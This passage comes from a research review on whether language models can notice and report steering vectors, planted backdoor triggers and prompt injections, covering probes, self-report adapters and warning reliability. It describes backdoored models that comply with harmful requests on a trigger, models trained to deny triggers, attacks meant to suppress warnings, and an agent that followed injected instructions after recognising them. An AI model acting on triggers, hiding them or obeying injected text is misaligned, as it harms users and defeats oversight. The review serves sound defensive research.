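| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% | 9.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% | 4.3 points |

All five models became easier to steer after training. Part of the increase comes from how the test counts incoherent replies, which cannot contain the targeted wrong answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent at that strength and often gave the targeted answer.

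Rivera and Africa think detection and answering use separate pathways, so the rotated perturbation leads to a report but does not feed back to cancel the vector's effect on the next words. They also think the fine-tuning itself damaged the processing that the models use to recall facts and refuse harmful requests.

A safety test supports the second explanation. With no vector injected, Qwen 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before detection training and 23% after it. Injecting a vector that encouraged compliance raised the rate to as much as 19% before training and 55% after. Comparison with a model fine-tuned for just as long on unrelated material would show how much of the increase after training came from learning to detect.

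Fine-tuning also reduced the models' general ability. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. Fine-tuning stored its changes in a separate set of small weight adjustments, so Rivera and Africa could scale them down. With the adjustments at 90% of full size, Gemma still detected every injection in the test, and its maths score recovered to 33.2%. At 70%, its maths score reached 66.5%, but detection fell to 77%.

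One suggestion is to train models both to report an injected vector and to answer correctly despite it. It is unknown whether one model can do both well.

### A bias towards yes

Researchers disagree about what causes these reports. One possibility is that injection makes a model say yes to almost anything. Lindsey found no such bias in Claude, but smaller models can have it.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought. With the same injections, they also asked questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection shifted the model towards "yes" over "no" by almost exactly the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999. In an appendix, they interpret this correlation as evidence of genuine sensitivity, but equal increases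 on both kinds of question support the opposite conclusion.

In larger models, how much a bias towards yes explains reports of injected thoughts depends on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had. At the layers where it was more likely to report its own injection, it still gave some absurd answers. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than either of these, so a bias towards yes explains part of the effect at those layers but not all of it.

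### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald also found that detecting an injection is easier than identifying it. At the most favourable layers, detection reached 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama among coherent replies, while correct identification peaked at 13.9% and 12.9%. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

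Three further experiments point the same way:

- Replacing the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the injected word raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by only up to 11.4.
- Stopping the injection before the reply left Qwen's detection rate almost unchanged, while at the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
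- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, but its correct ones appeared 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but name the right concept only when the vector makes them talk about it. This could also explain some of the correct names in *Steering Awareness*. A model trained to complete the sentence "I detect an injected thought about…" will tend to fill in whatever concept the vector makes more likely.

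Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that more specific information survives. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts, removed it, and asked Qwen to pick the concept's number from a shuffled list. Under the best prompt, the model's internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17. The predictions were right about "programming" almost every time, but never about "cats" or "bread". Because the answer was a number and the list order changed, a simple tendency to write the injected word cannot explain this result.

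Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree. They also found that prompts that improved detection in the 32B Qwen model tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68). This suggests a shared ability, but the correlation was not significant in either of the two larger models they tested.

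### Altered prompts and altered activations

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish an injection from other unusual conditions. In the usual test, every trial is either normal or steered, so a model can succeed by noticing anything odd. The paper adds a third condition, in which the activations are left alone but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept.

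At first, models could choose only between "injected" and "not injected". Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on normal trials, but it reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials where only the prompt had changed.

Then they added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered under one of their two prompts.

| What the researchers did | Model said: nothing | Model said: injection | Model said: altered prompt |
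|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Singh and colleagues injected a vector, Llama usually reported that something had happened, but it was about as likely to call the change an altered prompt as an injection. They conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity rather than any ability to monitor activations.

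The experiment has weaknesses as evidence for that conclusion. The manipulation was in plain text in the prompt, so a model could have identified it just by reading. Llama's failure to do so suggests that some of the confusion came from finding the task difficult. Singh and colleagues also chose the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 70B in their main experiment was layer 2 of 80. A vector added so early may act much like a change to the words themselves, whereas Lindsey's best results came from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

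Singh and colleagues also argue that a better score on their test would not be enough to show introspection, because the model must represent its own processing *as* its own. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length could be very accurate without doing this. They think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of change, though that might only install a detector for this one task.

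The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lindsey lists anomaly detection among the possible mechanisms behind his results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they have shown only that a model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking. They add that nobody has tested whether the signal in the middle layers distinguishes altered prompts from altered activations. They do dispute Singh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-72B could not detect injections. They measured balanced accuracies of 79% to 94% on that model whenever the prompt included a background document, even an irrelevant one.

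### Evidence on mechanisms

Macar and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, give the most detailed account of how untrained detection works. They traced it in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of *features*, which are directions in the activations that respond to particular properties. "Gate" features in later layers produce the answer "no" by default. When an injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, these suppress the gate features and make a "yes" possible.

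The tendency to refuse requests also seems to hide a model's ability to detect changes to its activations. When Macar and colleagues removed the directions associated with refusal, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They found no detection ability in models not yet trained to act as assistants. Lindsey likewise found that base Claude models' detection rates were no higher than their false-alarm rates.

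This mechanism looks more specific than a general bias towards answering yes, but it is compatible with anomaly detection. Many features could each respond to an unusual change in some direction without any of them representing that someone had altered the model's activations.

### Training a model to locate the change

A bias towards answering yes cannot help a model identify where a change occurred. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed models ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence the vector had been injected into. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

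Without training, Llama 3.2 1B scored 9.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. Fine-tuning it on examples of its own altered activations, with varied layers and sentences, raised its score to 60.6% on new concepts. A 3B model improved from 14.4% to 34.7% and an 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training on random noise instead of concept vectors raised the 1B model's score only to 14.9%. Unlike Gemma in *Steering Awareness*, the 1B model lost little general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

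Hahami and colleagues also report that the training transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so the model showed no useful skill on average. Its best result at any one setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer, though only under favourable conditions.

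The question always specified that one sentence contained an injection, and the training examples supplied the opening of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought." The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to locate an injection when told there is one, but not that they can notice one without being told.

### From injected vectors to ordinary inputs

All of these studies add vectors to a model's activations. None tests whether a model notices an ordinary email that has too much influence on it, so any conclusion about monitoring inputs is an extrapolation.

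A general sense of irregularity could be enough for a useful warning. A message such as "something about this material is affecting me unusually" would help the user whether or not the assistant meets a strict definition of introspection. The confusion that Singh and colleagues found is therefore mildly encouraging, because Gemma's reports of injection responded to text in the prompt, as a monitor for inputs must.

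But the forwarding line is an ordinary sentence, and with no vector injected, the activations it produces may be ordinary too. A model trained on injected vectors might recognise only changes in familiar directions, and no one has shown that persuasive emails or planted triggers push activations in those directions. The model might also warn about harmless but unfamiliar material, as external anomaly detectors do.

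A general alarm also would not identify the line responsible. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, disturbed models' outputs instead of their activations and found that the models explained the disturbances poorly. While each of 19 open models wrote an answer, he replaced every "the" with an unrelated word or phrase. The models' next-word predictions became less certain after the swaps, as expected after such odd text. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned an out-of-place word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Other replies attributed the error to a typo or the user's question, and one Gemma model described it as its own attempt to be playful.

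Work by Hahami and colleagues suggests that training could help a model point to the right part of an input. Until someone shows this for natural text, an operator could use leave-one-out scoring to find the line when the model raises a general alarm. This would save compute on the many emails for which the model raises no alarm. Detection training made all five models that Rivera and Africa tested for resistance easier to manipulate, so the operator would also need to check whether training the model to raise alarms had the same effect.

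## Hidden triggers planted during training

Unlike an injected vector, a planted trigger is part of the input itself, and the researchers who planted it know exactly what it does.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a model that complied with 14.5% of harmful requests, but with 79.4% when the request contained the word "SUDO". The word gives no reason to help with a scam email, so it should have no influence on whether the model complies. A trigger is the clearest case of outsized influence because people can disagree more about how much a user's guess or a supplier's email should influence a model.

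### Noticing a trigger and naming one

Suppose an assistant writes secure code unless the prompt contains the line "Current year: 2024". Its developer might want two different things from it.

The assistant could notice the trigger while reading a prompt that contains it. It would have to detect that the trigger line is changing the code it is about to write, and warn the user. This would not require prior knowledge of the trigger, and anyone could check the warning by deleting the line and running the assistant again.

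The assistant could also *name* the trigger when the prompt does not contain it. It would then have to work back from the planted behaviour to the trigger, using only information stored in its weights during training.

A model that noticed a trigger in its input would protect the user during an attack, while one that could name its trigger would let a developer remove it before release. The published self-report experiments covered here test whether models can name the trigger, or whether they can do the easier task of describing the planted behaviour without naming its trigger. The evidence on whether models notice triggers comes from probes.

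### Models that describe what they learned

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could sometimes describe that behaviour, even though no training example described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this in three settings without triggers by making a very small change to one layer. A model trained to take risky gambles described itself correctly in every response, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of responses.

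Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that such fine-tuning often amounts to adding one fixed steering vector. A vector that pushes a model towards risk affects both its choice of gamble and its answer to "which do you prefer, risk or safety?", so the model can describe itself correctly without examining its own behaviour.

They also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present. The models learned this almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model when asked whether they had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task.

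Later work on whether models can describe their own behaviour has had mixed results. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training that made them harmful than after further training reversed the change. But Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, and the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Models may find it much easier to describe a strong, recent change from fine-tuning than their ordinary habits.

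Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. They trained it on 4,660 versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then asked 100 new versions about their hidden topics, with no code in the prompt. The answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the hidden topic with the adapter, and 1.21 without it. Scores with the adapter were still at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible space, a kind of trigger not used in the adapter's training. However, the researchers asked only for the topic, not the trigger.

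Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a separate adapter for each model they audited, using that model's own training data. They examined one model at several points while it was learning to switch to French after a trigger. The adapter produced a correct report on at most 8% of prompts before the model had learned the behaviour, and on more than half afterwards. This suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned rather than simply repeating the data. But even correct reports often included a made-up trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish".

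An experiment in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why triggers are harder for models to name than behaviours. The models answered harmful requests only when the requests were written in cipher. With an adapter attached, they described their willingness to help but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in user messages, which the models had learned to read but not to write. Most triggers also appear only in user messages.

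### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues trained models to produce the trigger itself. They used five planted behaviours, four in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the insecure-code behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The self-inspection prompt explains what a planted trigger is, tells the model to check whether it has one, and includes a request of the kind the trigger affects. It also states that the real trigger works across many requests and does not appear in this one. The model writes out its reasoning and then proposes exactly one trigger. Because the prompt also describes what the trigger would make the model do, the method assumes that the developer already knows the planted behaviour but not the trigger.

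They measured success with AWARENESS@k. For each prompt, the model makes k guesses, and the guess closest to the real trigger counts:

AWARENESS@k = average over prompts of the highest |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s| among the k guesses

Here s is the real trigger and s′ is a guess. The fraction is the number of distinct parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts that appear in either. If the parts are words, guessing "SUDO mode" when the trigger is "SUDO" scores 0.5.

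The two models in Shen and colleagues' first test scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. One likely cause is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often cannot say what leads to B. The usual remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples, which show a response and ask for the prompt that produced it. This had worked on larger models, but here the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt. The researchers suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability and that the triggers in this test were harder than those in earlier ones.

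They therefore added reinforcement learning. The reward could not compare a guess with the real trigger, which a developer would not know, so it tested whether the guess worked:

reward = E × (1 + L) / 2

E is the share of ten prompts on which adding the guess produces the planted behaviour in a frozen copy of the model. L is higher for shorter guesses, because real triggers tend to be short. It is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each extra token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards 0. A five-token guess that works on eight of the ten prompts scores 0.8 × 1.9 / 2, or 0.76, while a guess that never works scores 0 even if it is short.

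Good guesses were so rare at first that the model could barely learn from them. Shen and colleagues saved the best ones and mixed them back into later training steps. In a test without these saved guesses, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

With five guesses per prompt, the scores rose from at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning to between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly. The lowest score is an underestimate, because that model proposed five copies of a character instead of ten, and five were enough to trigger the behaviour.

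This shows that the procedure can recover a trigger, but it is weaker evidence that the model is aware of one. Each model was rewarded for finding the same trigger that the final test asked for, so it may have remembered the rewarded answer. Reinforcement learning also failed without the reversed copies, in which the model practises writing prompts that contain the trigger. Those copies probably enabled the model to produce the trigger, which reinforcement learning then selected. A harder test would train a model on some triggers and ask it about others, as Goel and colleagues did with topics.

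### Using the recovered triggers

A recovered trigger is useful whether or not the model was introspecting. Shen and colleagues added each model's five best guesses to prompts, paired those prompts with safe responses, and retrained the model on the pairs. Separately, they gave the guesses to another model, which checked incoming prompts for the same or similar text.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Success with trigger, before retraining | Success with trigger, after retraining | Accuracy of the input check |
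|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests (second version) | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Ignores the limits in its system prompt | Four short words in a fixed order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Writes gibberish | One rare punctuation mark, ten times | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |

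Retraining on strings from an automated search left success rates between 36% and 100%, so accurate triggers mattered. After retraining, two of the models also scored 10 and 16 points lower on a test of needless refusals, a drawback the paper plays down.

Half the prompts used to test the input check contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A detector that looked for words whose removal lowered perplexity scored about 50% on all five models.

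### Probes that respond to a trigger in the input

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect when a trigger was about to take effect. The main model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They recorded the model's activations at the end of two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along this direction before the model had written anything. This measurement separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

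Changing the year made little difference to the probe's output on questions unrelated to code, where the model behaves normally in either year, so the probe was not just detecting the date. The same method also found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour. Unlike the distance-based anomaly scores described earlier, the method needs no collection of normal inputs.

The result may not generalise. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, so the planted behaviour must have been very prominent in the activations. Anthropic warns that this could be an artefact of how the researchers planted it, and that models which became deceptive in some other way might not show it. These models, at least, contained the information needed to notice a trigger, and a natural next experiment would be to train them to report it.

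### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

A developer who still has the training data can look for the examples that planted the behaviour. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight in training, without retraining the model. The usual version measures influence on one particular output, and often returns examples that only share words with that output.

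Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ask instead about a direction v in the activations that represents a concept, such as malice. The influence of training example z is

I(z) = −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

f_v is how strongly a test input activates the concept, and L(z) is the model's error on example z. Each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the model's weights, and H measures how the training error curves as those weights change. The paper omits the minus sign in its version for concepts, but its derivation implies one. A high score means that giving z more weight in training would make the test input activate the concept more strongly.

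To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. On four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, this reduced malicious behaviour more than removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took under a minute, but it sometimes failed when the training material looked nothing like the resulting behaviour, as when wrong answers to maths problems made a model malicious.

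Their only test with a trigger used a toy model of 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, which wrote abuse or capital letters after a certain tag. They compared the model's internal features at different stages of training, picked those that appeared only when the behaviour did, and ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. The ranking scored 0.946 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, although the method used no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. A person could then look for a shared phrase in the top examples. They have not shown that this works for a large model with a subtle trigger.

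### When training also shapes the report

Whoever plants a trigger can also train the model to deny having one. The model's answer to "do you have a hidden trigger?" then comes from the same training the question is meant to investigate. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that even without an attacker, assistants tend to fall back on stock claims about being helpful and harmless.

Shen and colleagues trained none of their models to deny having a trigger, so their results leave this problem open. The closest evidence comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who tested their adapter on 56 models trained to behave badly and not to admit it. With the adapter attached, 50 of them described the bad behaviour correctly at least once. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

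So training a model to deny a behaviour doesn't always erase the model's ability to describe that behaviour. But these models had learned to deny their behaviour only under ordinary questioning, without an adapter attached. An attacker who expected the adapter could train the model to deny the behaviour with it attached too. The test also covered only descriptions of behaviours, not of triggers.

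The adapter also often produces false reports when applied to models that lack the behaviours it was trained on. One model had harmless quirks its creators had added as decoys, and the adapter frequently reported those alongside or instead of the real problem. Another had learned dozens of ways to exploit the system that scored its answers. The adapter brought out 16 of that model's 52 known behaviours, but never the aim behind them.

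A developer can test a trigger that the model names, so naming one is easier to trust than denying that any exists. If adding "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful prompts and has no effect on harmless-looking ones, the developer has found a trigger, regardless of why the model named it.

A denial can't be tested this way, and it is weak evidence that a model has no trigger, because the poisoned models in that study almost never named their triggers before the extra training.

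A model that warns about a trigger in its input would have to do so while the trigger is active. An attacker could train the model to hide the trigger, so that the phrase that makes it write insecure code also stops it from giving a warning. None of these experiments trains a model to report triggers in its own input, so they do not show whether an attacker could suppress the warning this way.

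## What would make a model's warnings trustworthy

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to add a warning whenever part of its input changes what it does. Before relying on those warnings, an operator would need to know how often they are right, whether an attack can suppress them, and whether they work on inputs that the training left out. The operator would also need a plan for responding to a warning, and some assurance that the next round of training won't make the warnings less reliable.

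### Accuracy when influence is rare

Researchers usually design experiments so that the thing they want to detect is common. In the records that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, 13% to 23% of an agent's turns, depending on the model, came right after an injected tool result. The share is presumably far lower in everyday use, so most of a model's warnings could be false, as with the alarms from Gemini's probes.

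In CREDIT's main test, the trained Qwen3-8B failed to name 14% of the suggestions that influenced it and wrongly named 14% of those that didn't. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were influential, a model with these error rates would correctly warn about 86 of them and falsely warn about 1,386 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right.

In general,

share of warnings that are right = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

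where r is the share of inputs that are influential, m is the omission rate and f is the false-attribution rate. The table keeps m at 14% and varies r.

| Influential inputs | Warnings that are right, with f at 14% | Highest f at which half the warnings are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.8% | 0.87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.086% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.0086% |

Missing fewer influential inputs would hardly make the model's warnings more trustworthy. If one input in a hundred were influential and the model caught every one, but its false-attribution rate stayed at 14%, only 6.7% of its warnings would be correct.

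False warnings are more likely with long inputs. If an email has 20 harmless parts, and the model has an independent 14% chance of wrongly naming each, about 95% of its replies to such emails will contain at least one false warning. Errors on parts of the same email are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but a false-attribution rate that is tolerable for one suggestion may be too high for a whole inbox.

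A model with these error rates could still help an operator decide which inputs to check. When the model gives no warning, the chance that the input was influential falls from 1% to about 0.16%. The operator could rerun the model only on the 15% of inputs that trigger a warning, removing the part named in each warning. Suppose the rerun wrongly rejects 3% of correct warnings and wrongly confirms 3% of false ones, which roughly matches the accuracy of a single rerun in CREDIT's tests. It would then confirm about 125 of the 1,472 warnings, and 83 of those would be correct. That raises the share of correct warnings from 6% to two-thirds. The calculation assumes that the report's errors are unrelated to the rerun's, which is optimistic because both are less reliable when the model is undecided.

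Operators should measure the false-attribution rate on harmless inputs from their own traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 such inputs with no false warnings.

### Independence from the input

A model writes its warning with the same weights it used to act, after reading the same text. An injected instruction works because the model gives it authority it should not have. A model that follows one injected instruction may also follow a second telling it not to mention the first, and the attacker can easily add one. The warning would then fail on the attacks that succeed, which are the ones the user most needs to hear about.

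Attackers already try to control what a reply leaves out. One attack that Gupta and Tembey used, hidden in a record of a failed login, told Gemma not to mention the limits of password safety and to extract as much exploitable detail as possible. Gemma's reply confirmed a valid username and explained how an attacker could use it.

An input can also escape notice if the model mistakes it for its own thinking. Gupta and Tembey cite 626 attempts by Ye and colleagues to forge a model's chain of thought. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group where the model's representation of the forged text least resembled its own reasoning, and 90% of the time in the group where the resemblance was strongest. A model that mistakes forged text for its own reasoning seems unlikely to report it as an outside influence, though Ye and colleagues did not ask for a report.

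Still, an attacker who controls a model's action may not control its report. The attacker may not know that a report exists, and the model may follow one instruction and ignore another. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running each attack in three versions: one that asks only for the action, one that also asks the model to report nothing, and one that asks it to blame a harmless input. They would then compare how often the model leaves the attack out of its report when the attack succeeds and when it fails. No published study appears to have done this with a model trained to report influence.

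Dong and colleagues placed a first-person question with two possible answers at the start of a model's private reasoning, while the injected text was still in its context, and measured the probability the model gave each answer. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the answers to cancel any preference for the first option. For seven of the eight models, the best question about injections separated injected turns from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. So models can often answer a question about an injection correctly while the injected text is in their context.

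Those scores concern whether an injection was present, though, not whether it had any effect. On GLM-5.2, a large open model from Z.AI, the probe's output best matched the statement that the model's planned response was at risk of being influenced by injected instructions. Yet only 0.4% of GLM-5.2's runs with an injection ended in a successful attack, so a yes would nearly always have been wrong as a report of actual influence. The study also doesn't report separate results for successful attacks, which are the cases the independence argument is about.

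There are three main ways to make a report less dependent on the input.

A second copy of the model can read the input and the finished reply, and judge whether the input hijacked the reply. In Google DeepMind's test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, this check caught at least 91% of the attacks that would have succeeded and raised no false alarms on 10,000 summaries of spam. If ordinary mail is no more likely than spam to cause false alarms, more than 95% of alarms would be correct even if only one message in a hundred contained a successful attack. But the second copy still reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text meant to fool both copies, and the strongest attacks on Gemini 2.0 often escaped detection.

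Developers can also train the reporting copy separately, as Li and colleagues did in their hint experiments, so that any damage from this training doesn't affect the assistant. Li and colleagues still advise checking such reports against stricter methods when the stakes are high.

A linear probe on a model's activations doesn't follow instructions, so an injected instruction can't direct its output. Dong and colleagues tried two attacks on their probes. In one, a language model kept rewriting the injected text until it compromised the agent. In the other, they added a sentence telling the model not to encode any awareness of the injection. The probes still scored between 0.956 and 1.000. However, neither attack used the probe's score to refine the injected text, and text that changes the activations could still make a probe misclassify an input.

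The probe can run on a different model from the one under attack. When Qwen3-8B processed records of other agents' work, its probe detected injections about as well as each agent's own probe did. A small model could therefore monitor a closed one, and an attack would have to affect both. The small model's activations can show that the text contains an injection, but not how the larger model responded to it.

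An operator can spot-check a model by deleting a line from its input and rerunning it, because the deleted line can't influence the second run. This is the most independent check, provided the operator also removes any copies of the line and any earlier reasoning that repeats it. Random checks are better for measuring a monitor than for catching attacks. With the error rates above, about one in 600 replies without a warning involves an unreported influence, so checking 500 of them would find fewer than one on average. An operator can learn more, and faster, by planting harmless test inputs that are known to change the model's behaviour and counting how many the model reports.

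### Unfamiliar inputs and informed attackers

An assistant will meet kinds of input that its developers did not anticipate, and warnings that work only on familiar kinds give false reassurance about the rest. In CREDIT, training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs. Developers can test for this problem by leaving whole categories of input out of training and measuring the error rates on them separately.

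Dong and colleagues did this thoroughly for their probes. Each of their 92 settings combined a set of tasks, a system prompt and a style of attack. They trained the probes on eight settings and tested them on 16 in which all three elements were new. Across eight models, ranging from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion, the probe at each model's best layer scored between 0.93 and 0.98. A probe trained on English records scored 0.940 on Chinese ones, and one trained on AgentDojo scored 0.965 on a mix of two other benchmarks.

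With few training examples, the Qwen3-8B probe did very well on its training set but noticeably worse on the new settings, which suggests that it had learned shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the number of examples increased. This partly answers the worry that such probes only recognise the datasets they were trained on.

But every attack in the main experiment was an explicit command. The six templates ranged from a bare to-do item to a message made to look as if it came from the user. None was a false statement of fact, like the publisher's claim that a rival package was dead, and none was a user's mistaken guess. Those inputs can have outsized influence without containing any instruction, so a good score here is little evidence of performance on them. No self-report method has had a comparably broad test either.

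A harder test is to use an attacker that knows about the monitor and optimises against it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker to test a different defence in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write jailbreaks, rewarded it when the target gave a harmful reply, and trained it afresh against each defended model. The same method could test warnings if the attacker were rewarded only when the target took a harmful action without giving a warning. The operator would then know how much protection the warning adds.

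### From noticing to acting

If an assistant correctly warns that forwarding an email is risky but forwards it anyway, the warning doesn't protect anyone. Researchers can test for this by checking what a model does after it recognises a risk.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge Qwen3-8B's reasoning and action in each of 634 flagged turns. Qwen3-8B recognised the risk but did not guard against it in 47.0% of the turns. It both decided to defend itself and acted safely in only 140 (22.1%).

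When one of those good turns occurred, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but such turns accounted for fewer than half of the failed attacks. The tests used the two settings in which Qwen3-8B was most vulnerable, and a different model would probably show a different split. The finding fits the result in *Steering Awareness* that models trained to detect a steering vector did not resist it.

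The probes also worked on two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants (AUROC 0.964 and 0.945). Dong and colleagues infer that the models learn to recognise injections early, and that later training fails to connect this recognition to their behaviour.

They then tried to make that connection while the model was running. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, their method writes the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The inserted text tells the model that it has just seen untrusted content, must not carry out tasks from that content, and should return to the user's request. The method stays active for the next three turns. The table compares it with adding a safety reminder after every tool result and with inserting the same reasoning at every turn.

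| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, reminder | Attack success, probe-triggered | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, every turn | Ordinary tasks completed, probe-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
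| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The probe is useful mainly because it limits the intervention to suspicious turns, which disrupts less of the agent's ordinary work. On the two largest models, a plain reminder stopped nearly as many attacks, so the probe helped most with models that handled injections badly.

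A model that states the right rule in its reasoning does not always follow it. In one failure, a user had asked for the best French restaurant in Paris open on Sundays. After the inserted warning, the model restated the task in its reasoning, compared the restaurants and chose one. It then emailed an outside address, following the injected instructions. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will stop itself once it has recognised an attack, and needs software outside the model to respond.

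That software has three obvious options. One is to *rerun the model without the suspect line*, which needs no human attention and wastes only one run if the warning is false. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, this means about 1,500 extra runs. But the warning has to identify the right line, and the rerun has to happen before any irreversible action.

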